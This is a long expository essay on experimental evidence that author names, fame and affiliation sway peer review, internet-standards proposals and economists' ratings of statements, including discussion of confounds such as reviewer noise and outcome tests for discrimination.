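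Okike and colleagues had also planted five subtle errors in the manuscript to test whether reviewers check less carefully when they trust the author. Reviewers in both groups found equally few, on average fewer than one each. The famous names therefore raised the ratings with no sign that they made reviewers less careful, though with so few errors found, neither group could have done much worse than the other. Okike suggested that reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues.

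We also can't tell from the errors whether the paper deserved to be accepted, because that depends on how serious they were and on everything else in it. The two surgeons hadn't written the manuscript, so their reputations were no evidence about it. The reviewers had no way to know this, so trusting the names could have been reasonable even though it misled them.

Boudreau describes a trial, published in 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had recently accepted, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers found about two of the eight errors on average, and hiding the authors' names made no significant difference. But the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection were about half as high when the names were hidden, the opposite of what happened with the eminent surgeons. Godlee and colleagues had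 kept the paper's original authors rather than choosing names for their prestige, and seeing those names made reviewers harsher than seeing none, as it did with Inoua's name.

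## Peer review with and without author names

Conferences and journals have tested how much names matter for ordinary submissions by running trials, each with hundreds of real papers, that show the authors' true names to some reviewers and hide them from others. Comparing the two sets of reviews measures how much a famous name helps a paper and how much an unknown name hurts it. Because each paper keeps its real author, famous authors' papers may also be better than the rest, and any comparison between famous and unknown authors has to allow for that.

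### The WSDM 2017 trial

WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always shown reviewers the authors' names. When its organizers considered hiding them in 2017, the program chairs decided to run an experiment first. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe randomly dividing 242 reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which saw names and affiliations. Each of the 500 submissions went to two reviewers from each group, so no author could complain of being in the wrong group. However, 47 submissions ended up with only three reviews. The experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it covers their recommendations but not the final decisions.

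To allow for differences in quality, Tomkins and colleagues used the reviewers who had not seen the names. They combined each of these reviewers' score and ranking of a paper into one number, averaged the numbers for the paper, and scaled the result to have a standard deviation of 1. They then modelled the chance $p$ that a reviewer who did see the names would give the paper a positive score:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \sum_k \gamma_k w_k$$

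Here $q$ is the quality score, and each $w_k$ is 1 if the paper has a certain trait, such as a famous author, and 0 if it doesn't. If names have no influence and $q$ captures quality fully, every $\gamma_k$ should be zero. Having trait $k$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma_k}$. A multiplier of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) into 2 to 4 (a 33% chance).

| Trait of the paper | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
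|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Top university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 0.71 to 1.86 |
| Mostly academic authors | 1.07 | 0.68 to 1.67 |
| From the United States | 1.01 | 0.66 to 1.55 |
| At least one female author | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and the top universities were 50 leading computer science departments. Famous authors had at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall. In the fitted model, a paper of average quality with none of these traits had about a 14% chance of a positive score. A famous author raised the chance to 21%, and adding a top university and a top company raised it to 47%.

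The last four multipliers are not statistically significant, but their intervals are wide enough to include sizeable effects. When Tomkins and colleagues combined their gender result with those of earlier studies, the disadvantage for women became significant. Some of those studies only compared a journal before and after it began hiding names, so other changes over the same years could have contributed to their results.

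Seeing names did not make reviewers kinder or harsher overall. On a scale from −6 to 6, reviewers who saw names gave an average score of −2.07 and those who didn't gave −1.90, a difference that could easily be chance. When the chairs revealed the names for the discussion, reviewers who hadn't known them changed 41 scores, while the others changed 32. That difference could also be chance, so there is little sign that reviewers changed scores because they learned whose paper it was.

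Names also affected bidding, in which reviewers mark the papers that interest them before the chairs assign papers. Reviewers who saw names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who did not. They were also more likely to bid for papers from top companies (odds multiplier 1.17) and top universities (1.13). They did not bid significantly more for papers by famous authors.

### How noise can imitate a source effect

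The regression can isolate the effect of names only if the quality score accounts for all the real differences in quality. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that a noisy quality score can make the WSDM test report a bias that doesn't exist.

Suppose the true quality of famous authors' papers averages 60 and that of other papers averages 50, and that half of the variation in scores within each group is noise. Reviewers who see no names give a score of 55 to one paper from each group. Each score probably differs from its group's average partly by luck, so the best estimate of each paper's true quality is halfway between its score and that average, which is 57.5 for the famous author's paper and 52.5 for the other. A fair reviewer who saw the names would therefore tend to rate the famous author's paper 5 points higher. The regression treats the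 two papers as equally good, so it attributes those 5 points to the name.

The noise at WSDM was about this large. The scores of two reviewers who had not seen the names correlated at only 0.38, which implies that noise made up about 45% of the variation in the average of two scores. Collecting more papers makes the problem worse, because the spurious difference stays the same size while the test becomes more likely to find it significant. When Stelmakh and colleagues simulated unbiased reviewers, a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time could do so half the time or more.

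Their simulations also produced false alarms when quality had a nonlinear effect on the log-odds, and when one reviewer's verdicts on several papers were not independent.

The way conferences assign reviewers creates a separate problem. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review. If lenient reviewers prefer papers by famous authors, those authors will receive kinder reviews from the group that sees names, even if seeing a name never changes a reviewer's verdict. Hiding names during bidding doesn't fully solve this, because conferences also use software to match reviewers with suitable papers. If the software matches each group separately, the two groups may get systematically different pairings. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing an artificial example, but the example doesn't show how often it happens.

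Under their proposal, all reviewers bid without seeing names. The software then chooses two reviewers for a paper, and a random draw decides which of them sees the names. Their analysis, the Disagreement test, uses each reviewer only once and discards the pairs who agreed. If names don't matter, the reviewer who saw them should be the more favourable one in about half of the remaining pairs, whatever the paper's quality.

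In a hypothetical study, pairs of reviewers read the same paper, but only one reviewer in each pair sees the author's name. The pairs disagree 40 times over papers by famous authors, and the reviewer who saw the name is the favourable one in 26 of those cases (65%). They disagree 100 times over other papers, where the figure is 45%. The researcher then repeatedly shuffles the verdicts between the two groups of papers and finds that chance produces a gap of 20 points or more about 4% of the time. The researcher doesn't have to estimate the papers' quality, because both reviewers in a pair read the same paper.

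Seeing any name might make reviewers stricter or kinder, whoever the author is. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that no test can reliably separate every possible shift of this kind from a bias towards particular authors. The researcher therefore has to assume something about the shift's form, for example that it changes the log-odds by the same amount for every paper.

They did not rerun the analysis on the WSDM reviews, and they write that they neither confirm nor disprove the biases reported there. Their criticism does not apply to the fall in the number of bids, which was measured by comparing two randomly chosen groups and needs no quality score. The three large multipliers are less secure. We would expect famous authors and those with top employers to write better papers, so noise in the quality score has probably inflated all three.

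### Two later conference trials

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the assignment problem at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. She randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't, all from the submission's subfield. The reviewers read a two-page summary and scored it from 1 to 10.

| Applicant | Names shown | Names hidden |
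|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Showing names raised the scores of senior applicants and those from top institutions, and barely changed the scores of others. The evidence is moderate, with p-values of 0.07 for the student effect and 0.18 for the institution effect after adjustment for the number of traits tested.

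When reviewers see names, an applicant can lose a place because other applicants' scores rise, even if their own score does not fall. The Cosyne conference accepted about 60% of submissions. If it had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, it would have accepted students 12 percentage points less often than comparable non-students, compared with about 1 point less often using only the scores from reviewers who did not see names. Hiding names would not have changed the gap between institutions at that acceptance rate, but at a 30% acceptance rate, hiding names would have cut the gap from 17 points to 7.

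The Cosyne scores also allow a rough estimate of how much noise might have mattered at WSDM. Noise alone could produce WSDM's multiplier for top universities only if papers from those universities had quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations above the rest. At Cosyne, the corresponding gap with names hidden was about half that. If WSDM was similar, noise explains about half of the effect on the log-odds, and the true multiplier is nearer 1.3 than 1.6.

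Uchida also looked at whether the reviewers were right to use the names. If names had helped them recognize good work, their scores should have predicted later success better than the scores of reviewers who didn't see names. After five years, both sets of scores predicted citations equally well. Citations may themselves favour well-known authors, which should have given the reviewers who saw names an advantage, so the equal result is evidence that the names didn't help them judge quality.

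In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers to predict each submission's citations and publication, and how engaging the talk would be. These beliefs explained most of the disadvantage for students. Reviewers mainly expected students' talks to be less engaging, and they also somewhat misjudged the quality of the papers. The beliefs did not explain the advantage of top institutions. Uchida considers this consistent with a preference for those institutions or for status itself, but the advantage could also reflect beliefs she didn't ask about.

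*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 530 submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making. Each submission had at least three blinded and three unblinded reviewers, according to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025). Showing names helped papers with senior co-authors and put Asian first authors at a disadvantage compared with white ones. Unlike at Cosyne, it also helped first authors who were PhD students. Again, both kinds of review predicted later publication about equally well.

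Only 40% of the top-rated papers under one system were also top-rated under the other. Reviewers disagree almost as much when the procedure stays the same, so the low overlap doesn't by itself show that names have a large effect. At the machine learning conference NIPS, parallel committees judged some of the same papers. Tomkins and colleagues report that the results implied a second selection would have accepted only 38 to 64% of the accepted papers again. Pleskac told INFORMS that variation between reviewers was by far the strongest effect in his trial, and suggested choosing among the best submissions by lottery. His team still recommended hiding names, according to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025).

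### Small effects at journals and in a survey

The economist Rebecca Blank ran the first large trial of this kind at the *American Economic Review* from 1987 to 1989 and published the results in 1991. She randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be refereed with or without the authors' names. Uchida calculated from Blank's figures that when referees saw names, the journal accepted papers from top-20 institutions 13.5 percentage points more often than other papers. When referees didn't see names, the gap was 11.5 points, so names accounted for only about 2 points of it.

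The effect of hiding names varied within the top 20 institutions. Authors at the highest-ranked institutions had similar acceptance rates with names (28.2%) and without them (29.5%). For authors at institutions just below these, hiding the names lowered the rate from 20.9% to 13.4%. Uchida found a similar pattern at Cosyne, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

In 2019 the journal *Functional Ecology* began a larger trial, covering about 3,700 papers over three years. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) reports that authors in wealthier countries received higher scores and more invitations to revise when reviewers knew who they were. Authors in poorer countries did about equally well either way. As at Cosyne, names helped some authors without hurting the rest. Fox and his colleagues found no sign that hiding names changed how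 men's papers fared relative to women's.

Reviewers at *Functional Ecology* were more willing to review papers without author names, and WSDM reviewers also bid for more papers when names were hidden. In Huber's experiment, seeing Smith's name made reviewers more willing to review, but Smith is a Nobel laureate, and very few submissions come from laureates.

Editors can still see authors' names when reviewers can't. *Editors Are Biased Too* (2024) reanalysed the same data and found that editors were more likely to invite a revision of a high-scoring paper if its first author was a man from a highly developed country. That analysis had to adjust for the papers' quality, so noise may have exaggerated its result too.

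The clearest null result comes from a survey experiment by Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate one abstract each. Scientists in the same discipline read the same abstract, but the author's affiliation was either a famous American university, a lesser-known American one or a lesser-known one abroad. The scientists scored the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20.

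The affiliations made almost no difference. Across all disciplines, the 99% confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than about 0.28 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. Nielsen and colleagues also asked whether the scientists would open the full paper or choose it for a conference talk. Only two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the lesser-known university. The results were much the same among participants who later answered a question about the affiliation correctly, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

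Only about 7% of the scientists invited took part, and those most impressed by famous universities may have been less interested in a study of how scientists judge research. Some participants may also have guessed the study's purpose when they saw Harvard or Stanford under the abstract. The survey offers good evidence that a famous affiliation has little effect on a careful, private rating of an abstract, but it did not test whether affiliation affects people's choice to read the abstract.

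### Why the results differ

Personal fame may matter more than an affiliation. Nielsen and colleagues used names from unrelated disciplines, so the participants had no reputation to go on. When Tomkins and colleagues put several earlier results on the same scale as their own, the odds multiplier was about 3.1 for Okike's two eminent surgeons and 1.02 for top-50 institutions in Blank's trial. But at WSDM, affiliations mattered as much as fame. Reviewers there could also see real authors' names, and may have known some who didn't meet the definition of fame.

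The length of the text is a less convincing explanation. An abstract leaves more uncertainty about quality than a full paper, so a sensible reader should give the affiliation more weight, but Nielsen's participants did not. Cosyne's reviewers also read only a short summary, and names seemed to influence them.

Competition for places can turn a small difference in ratings into a larger difference in outcomes. The effect of names on the institution gap at Cosyne was only about 0.13 standard deviations, barely above the smallest effect Nielsen's survey could rule out. But with a 30% acceptance rate, it would have changed the gap in acceptance by 10 percentage points. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes may also affect the ratings themselves, since nothing depended on their participants' answers. When asked about choosing a conference talk, however, participants showed no consistent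 preference for famous universities, although these estimates were less precise.

No trial has varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. The trials also differ in field, decade and type of participant.

### How often reviewers identify hidden authors

Reviewers often work out who wrote a paper even when the names are hidden. About 60% of the reviewers Fox's team surveyed knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right, so just over half had identified an author. They relied on clues such as the study site, species, methods and reference list, and few had seen the paper elsewhere with names on it. If the reviewers who identified an author reacted as though they had seen the names, the trial would have detected slightly less than half of the full effect.

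How often reviewers can identify authors varies by field. *Double Blind Review in the Age of Google and PowerPoint* cites a *Nature* editorial's estimate that reviewers can identify at least one author on about 40% of submissions. At Cosyne, where most submissions are early work, most guesses were wrong, although answering the question was optional. Uchida's results also held when she left out papers that were already online and reviews in which the reviewer had correctly guessed the authors.

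Famous authors are probably the hardest to hide. Tomkins and colleagues cite a computer program that identified authors 40 to 50% of the time, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 publications. If human reviewers also identify prolific authors more often, trials that hide names will underestimate the gain from a famous name more than the penalty for an unknown one.

### When authors may choose

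Some journals let authors decide whether to hide their names, which saves editors the work of checking. But if the authors who hide their names are mostly unknown, a missing name becomes a sign that the author is unknown.

*The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) reports that 12% of authors chose anonymity when 25 *Nature* journals offered it from 2015 to 2017. The rate was 4% at the most prestigious institutions and 13% at the least prestigious. The journals accepted 25% of the anonymized papers and 44% of the others. We can't tell how much of that gap came from removing the names, because the authors who chose anonymity differed from those who didn't.

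Smirnova and colleagues obtained better evidence from IOP Publishing, which began encouraging authors to remove their names at 57 physical science journals. The journals adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare journals that had it with journals that did not yet. They grouped first authors by citations, and even in the most cited group, 19% removed their names.

Across 156,015 submissions, encouraging authors to leave their names off raised acceptances by 5.6% for first authors with no citations and lowered them by 4.6% for those with 1 to 100. The 2.2% fall for those with more than 100 was not statistically significant. These figures include authors who kept their names on, so they don't measure the effect of anonymity itself. Smirnova and colleagues consider the benefit smaller than that of compulsory anonymity, but the policy costs a publisher almost nothing.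 They also warn that it depends on some well-known authors continuing to leave their names off, and that these authors may stop once they realize their names help them.

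## Missing author names in internet standards proposals

Between 2000 and 2003, busy staff at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community of engineers and computer scientists, left authors' names out of about a fifth of the emails announcing individual proposals. The authors had no say in this, unlike authors at journals where anonymity is voluntary. Simcoe and Waguespack studied what happened to the proposals announced without names.

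Computers use the IETF's protocols to assign internet addresses, route data and encrypt messages. Anyone can submit a proposal, known as an Internet Draft. It stays on a public server for six months while engineers discuss it on email lists and at three meetings a year. It then expires unless its authors have revised it, which restarts the six months, or the IETF has published it as a Request for Comments (RFC). Individual engineers submit most drafts on their own initiative, and about 7% of these become RFCs. The rest come from working groups, which each develop standards for a particular technology and often commission the drafts. About 47% of working group drafts become RFCs.

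### Why the missing names were close to random

When a draft arrived, clerical staff typed its title, authors, date and abstract into an email to the whole community. Submissions were growing so fast that in 1999 the staff began replacing some names with "et al." They told the researchers that they tried to include every name but gave up when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. The use of "et al." in the emails did rise sharply before each meeting. Whether an author's name was left out therefore depended largely on how busy the staff were when the draft arrived.

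Names were not omitted completely at random. Authors who rush to submit before a meeting may write less polished drafts, and readers have less time for each one, so these drafts might fail more often with or without names. By 2001, staff who used "et al." for an individual draft usually kept only the first author's name, so the hidden authors were mostly those further down the list, who may have contributed less.

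To deal with the first problem, Simcoe and Waguespack compared high-status authors with ordinary ones. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group, a job much like editing a journal. A group puts forward its candidate and a senior IETF official approves the choice, so most chairs are well known in the community. If names went missing mainly in busy periods, and busy periods hurt all drafts equally, then any extra loss for chairs' drafts measures the value of a chair's name:

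(chair hidden − chair shown) − (ordinary author hidden − ordinary author shown)

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

### What hiding a chair's name cost

The simplest comparison comes from a 2008 draft of the study, which Simcoe and Waguespack wrote with Lee Fleming. It covers individual proposals with two or three authors, except those that list a chair first.

| Share that became RFCs | All names shown | Some names missing |
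|---|---|---|
| One author was a chair | 13% | 4% |
| No author was a chair | 5 to 6% | 5 to 6% |

Without the chair's name in the email, a chair's proposal did about as well as anyone else's. But only 54 proposals had a hidden chair, and two of them (4%) became RFCs, compared with the seven expected at a rate of 13%. When the researchers added proposals with four authors, the estimated loss shrank to about 2 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.11).

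The 2009 draft uses a larger sample of 3,719 individual proposals, including 127 with a chair whose name was hidden. In its simplest model, having a chair whose name was visible raised the chance of publication by 10.1 percentage points, from a base of 5.5%, and hiding the name removed 6.6 of those points. The name in the email therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage. The other third could reflect better ideas or more experience. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011), puts the name's share at up to three-quarters.

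The 6.6-point estimate assumes that busy periods lower everyone's chance of publication by the same number of percentage points. In the same model, ordinary authors' chances fell by 5.1 points when names were missing, nearly to zero. Chairs' chances fell by 11.7 points, from 15.6% to 3.9%, a larger drop in points but a smaller one in proportion. If busy periods cut everyone's chances by the same proportion, chairs would lose more points even if nobody paid attention to names. The 2008 comparison avoids this problem because ordinary authors' chances did not fall there. The 2009 result also remained when Simcoe and Waguespack controlled for the date, the time left before the next meeting and several features of the proposal. Ordinary authors' chances then fell by only about 2.5 points, and chairs' chances fell by 5.8 points more than that.

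The order of authors doesn't seem to explain the result either. When the researchers left out every proposal with a chair listed first, hiding a chair's name still led to an extra drop of 6 to 9 points, depending on the chair's place in the list. These estimates were less precise.

Readers may have been responding to the chairs' publication records more than to their office. Counting an author's earlier RFCs instead of chairmanships gave the same two-thirds share. With both measures in one model, hiding an author with many RFCs still lowered the chance of publication, but the separate effect of hiding a chair fell to about one point and was no longer significant. Chairs tend to have published a lot, so the data can't fully separate the two. A sensible reader might use a record of successful proposals as evidence, though the result doesn't show that readers gave it the right weight.

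All this happened even though the names were barely hidden. The email usually linked to the proposal, so readers could see the names on its front page with one click, and those who didn't click may have guessed that "et al." included somebody important. Hiding the names completely would probably have hurt the chairs more.

### Attention before judgement

The IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages each. Engineers couldn't judge a proposal without opening it, and a familiar name in the email could help them decide which ones to open.

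Suppose any proposal has a 20% chance of publication once enough engineers have read it. If 60% of chairs' proposals get that many readers but only 20% of ordinary authors' proposals do, 12% of the chairs' proposals would become RFCs, compared with 4% of the others. The chairs' rate would be three times as high even though nobody judged their work more favourably. Huber's main comparison excluded this difference in readership, because the reviewers had agreed to read the paper before they saw a name, but the IETF figures combine attention and judgement.

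Simcoe and Waguespack looked for the effect on attention in the IETF's email archives. Engineers discussed the average individual proposal on 1.4 email lists. A chair's visible name added about 0.7 lists, and hiding the name removed about 0.5 of that increase. Proposals went through an average of 1.9 versions; a chair's visible name added about 0.7, and hiding it removed 0.6 of that increase. Hiding the name did not significantly reduce the total number of email replies. But in their 2008 draft, they counted replies in the first three days and found 33% more when a chair's name was visible. About two-thirds of that increase disappeared when the name was hidden.

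Early attention could help a proposal because comments can improve it and because authors who hear nothing may take the silence as rejection and give up. Attention might also lead a working group to adopt the proposal, but this explains little here, since groups adopted 3% of the proposals with a visible chair and 2% of those with a hidden one. Engineers may discuss a proposal because they already think well of it, and proposals usually need several revisions before publication, so the number of versions partly measures success. The figures are consistent with the attention explanation, but they don't prove that the extra discussion caused the extra publications.

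The second piece of evidence comes from 1,326 working-group drafts, which engineers tend to read whoever wrote them. Drafts with a chair among the authors became RFCs 18 percentage points more often than others. Hiding the chair's name changed this gap by only an estimated 0.1 points. A researcher with only publication rates might have attributed all 18 points to status. Simcoe and Waguespack concluded that names matter most when attention is scarce.

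However, only about 54 working-group drafts had a hidden chair, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 16 points. Names could easily have had as large an effect on these drafts as on individual proposals. The result is better evidence that names didn't explain most of the 18-point gap than that they had no effect.

### Becker's outcome test

To find out whether the IETF was right to use names in this way, Simcoe and Waguespack borrowed a method from the economics of discrimination. Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, which is using group membership as evidence of quality, from taste-based discrimination, which is favouring a group whatever its quality. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which looks at what happens after the decision. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) illustrates the test with bank loans.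 If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have been lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants.

At the IETF, the worry is that chairs had too easy a path to publication. Let $q$ be a proposal's quality, and let $c_H$ and $c_L$ be the lowest quality that the IETF will publish from high-status and ordinary authors. Favouritism means that $c_H$ is lower than $c_L$. If the two groups submit equally good work, the average quality of what they publish should then differ:

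$$E[q \mid q > c_H] < E[q \mid q > c_L]$$

If citations measure quality, the chairs' RFCs should receive fewer of them.

Simcoe and Waguespack tested this on 479 RFCs that began as individual proposals. Later RFCs cited the chairs' work significantly more, the opposite of what favouritism predicts. Because IETF participants write those RFCs and may cite prominent colleagues out of respect, the researchers also counted citations in US patents and academic journals, whose authors have less reason to care about status within the IETF. Patents showed no clear difference. Journals cited chairs somewhat less, but this was significant only in a model that also included the authors' past publications, which were associated with more journal citations. The researchers tentatively concluded that the names were useful signals of quality.

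Their 2008 draft, which covered 429 RFCs, had found no significant difference in any of the three kinds of citation, but its estimates were imprecise. By a rough calculation from its figures, chairs could have received about a quarter fewer citations from other RFCs, or about half as many from patents and journals, without the study detecting the difference.

### Why the citations can't settle it

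Even with a larger sample, the outcome test can also miss favouritism, because favouritism affects the weakest proposals that are published, while researchers usually compare the average quality of all published proposals. Suppose chairs submit three proposals of quality 40, 60 and 80, and ordinary authors submit three of quality 30, 50 and 70. The IETF publishes chairs' proposals of quality 40 or higher, but other authors' proposals only if they are 50 or higher. All three of the chairs' proposals and two of the ordinary authors' proposals become RFCs. Both groups of RFCs have an average quality of 60, so the test would show no difference despite the lower threshold for chairs.

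The test can also indicate favouritism that doesn't exist. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group of borrowers repays 71% of the time and the other 64%, because the first group contains more people who are well above the threshold. The test would wrongly suggest that the bank had held the first group to a higher standard.

Simcoe and Waguespack acknowledge that they had to assume chairs and ordinary authors submit work of similar quality. Their results make this doubtful, because about a third of the chairs' advantage remained when the chairs' names were missing. If chairs write better proposals, their RFCs should receive more citations under equal standards, so there could be some favouritism even though patents cite both groups' RFCs equally.

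A chair's name may also attract comments that improve a proposal, in which case the finished RFC may deserve its citations. An ordinary author's proposal might have become just as good with the same help, but it expired before becoming an RFC, so there are no citations to compare. The test would then show that the IETF had published good work, but not that it had picked the most promising proposals.

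Gaebler and Goel's remedy is to conclude that a group faces a higher standard only if decision-makers accept its members less often and those they accept do better afterwards. They proved that this combined test gives the right answer under the main condition that one group's share of the applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as quality rises. At the IETF, ordinary authors' proposals became RFCs less often, but those RFCs didn't clearly earn more citations. The test therefore gives no firm evidence of favouritism, but it doesn't rule it out.

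Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, applied the combined test to ICLR, a machine learning conference that makes its rejected submissions public. They could therefore also check whether one group's rejected papers were stronger, as they should be if that group faced a higher standard. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. Among 10,416 papers with borderline scores, the conference was less likely to accept those without an author from a top-25 institution than others with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 percentage points for papers whose authors readers could identify from an online version, and 0.2 points for the rest.

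Yet 27 tests of how papers fared later, comparing authors by institution, country and gender, produced no reliable evidence that any group had faced a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the area chairs, who decide borderline cases, may have treated a prestigious institution as a sign of quality. If they judged that sign accurately, the weakest accepted papers from each group would be equally good, and an outcome test would show no difference in standards. The area chairs would still have used information that ICLR's rules are meant to exclude from the decision.

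## Economists rating statements with randomized sources

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, and randomized the source named for each statement. Agreement fell when they replaced a mainstream thinker with a less conventional one, and fell further when they named no source. To look for bias, they compared how different kinds of economists reacted to the same names. Unlike outcome tests, this doesn't require a record of how published work fared later. The experiment shows clearly that sources changed the ratings, but it gives weaker evidence that the economists were wrong to use them.

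### Fifteen statements and their sources

In one statement, Carmen Reinhart claimed that economics, unlike most other sciences, had made little progress in closing its gender gap. She called this serious because economists influence public policy, and added that the hurdles women face are real. Some participants saw the statement attributed to Reinhart, whom the survey introduced as a Harvard professor who had written a book on financial crises. Others saw it attributed to Diane Elson, a British economist and sociologist who wrote *Male Bias in the Development Process*. A third group saw no source.

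Each of the other statements also had a mainstream source and a less mainstream one. Adam Smith was paired with Karl Marx, for example, and the former Harvard president Larry Summers with Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister. Most of the statements criticized some aspect of mainstream economics, because the researchers expected ideology to show most when a text challenges the reader's views. For most sources, the researchers added an affiliation and a book title, such as *Rethinking Marxism*, to bring out the ideological contrast, so participants were reacting to a short description as well as a name.

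Some of the classifications are debatable. *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019), the discussion paper that preceded the article, lists the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman as less mainstream than Dani Rodrik of Harvard. It also lists Kenneth Arrow, a laureate and a founder of modern mathematical economics, as less mainstream than John Maynard Keynes. The researchers acknowledge that their two categories simplify a continuum.

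They collected email addresses from the websites of economics departments, government agencies, research institutes and think tanks, and ran the survey from October 2017 to April 2018. They estimated the response rate very roughly at 15%, which is probably too low because many people on the mailing list weren't economists. Of the 3,288 people who started, 454 left during the opening questions about their background and 409 left later. About 92% of those who finished were academics with a PhD in economics.

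Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale and their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Those in the arms with sources saw one of the two names, drawn at random for each statement, so the same person saw both kinds of source. Those in the no-name arm saw no source for any of the 15 statements and were told that sources had been left out so that they would judge the statements on content alone.

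Huber and colleagues avoided lying by using a paper's two true authors, but in this survey one of the two sources for each statement was false. Fewer than a dozen participants wrote in to report a wrong attribution. Nearly all of them had noticed the statement credited to Smith or Marx and thought the attribution was a mistake.

### What changing the source did

| Source shown | Agreed | Disagreed | Change in mean agreement |
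|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 62% | 22% | |
| Less mainstream | 52% | 29% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| None | 46% | 34% | −0.35 standard deviations |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model in the discussion paper. On the five-point scale, replacing the mainstream source lowered agreement by 0.26 points, and removing it lowered agreement by 0.41. Replacing the source reduced agreement with 12 of the 15 statements, and removing it reduced agreement with all 15.

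A less mainstream name therefore did better than no name, by about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas in Huber's experiment the little-known author's name did worse than no name. But the less mainstream sources here were well known, and included Marx, Sigmund Freud and the economist Thomas Piketty. Economists apparently gave some credit to prominent thinkers of many schools, and more to mainstream ones. The experiment can't show how they would have treated someone they had never heard of.

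The comparison with no name is also harder to interpret than the one between the two kinds of source, because only the no-name arm received the instruction about judging content. That instruction may have made people look harder for weaknesses, so some of the 0.35 could come from it rather than from the missing name.

Replacing the source made no clear difference on three statements, which paired Rodrik with Krugman, Friedrich Hayek with Freud, and Irving Fisher with John Kenneth Galbraith. Javdani and Chang suggest that the ideological distance within these pairs was too small. That is plausible for Rodrik and Krugman, but less so for Freud and Hayek, who championed free markets. The statement attributed to them was about non-rational impulses in human reasoning, and economists may have considered the founder of psychoanalysis as good an authority on that as Hayek, which would mean they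 were responding to expertise.

### What economists said they did

At the end of the survey, participants answered a question about the proper grounds for rejecting a claim or argument. About 82% chose its substance alone, 18% chose the substance together with the author's views, and 0.5% chose the author's views alone.

Economists who said a statement should be judged on its substance alone were influenced by the sources about as much as those who thought the author mattered too. According to the discussion paper, a less mainstream source lowered agreement by 0.22 standard deviations in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Removing the source lowered it by 0.34 and 0.35, respectively.

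The question was about rejecting an argument. An economist can, without contradiction, believe that nobody should reject an argument because of who made it and still rely on the author's record when a statement comes with hardly any argument. The question also asked what people should do, and people can fall short of their own standards without noticing. Each economist saw only one version of each statement, so none of them could see whether another name would have changed their answer. For the same reason, asking readers of AI safety arguments whether they are influenced by prominent names would be a poor substitute for an experiment.

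### Three tests for biased updating

Javdani and Chang considered two explanations for their results. Under unbiased updating, economists give more weight to mainstream sources because those sources are more credible. Under biased updating, they do so because mainstream sources are likely to confirm what mainstream economists already believe, or because those sources are authorities. Javdani and Chang set out three tests in the discussion paper to distinguish these explanations.

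The first test uses the confidence ratings. If people update without bias, a more credible source should make them more confident in their answers, because it provides better information. But replacing the mainstream source changed average confidence by less than 0.01 standard deviations, and removing it lowered confidence by 0.02, neither of which was statistically significant. The researchers argue that bias can change a person's verdict without affecting confidence. For example, someone might accept a story from Fox News but reject the same story just as confidently if it came from the *New York Times*.

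The test assumes that better evidence always makes people more confident in their verdict. Suppose a reader thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true when a trusted economist makes it, and 40% likely when a distrusted one does. They should lean towards agreeing in the first case and disagreeing in the second, with equal confidence. Unchanged confidence is also a poor sign of bias. People who give an authority too much weight treat the name as strong evidence, so it should make them more confident, perhaps more than it would a reasonable reader. The ratings may mostly have measured how well people thought they knew the topic, and specialists did report slightly higher confidence than other economists.

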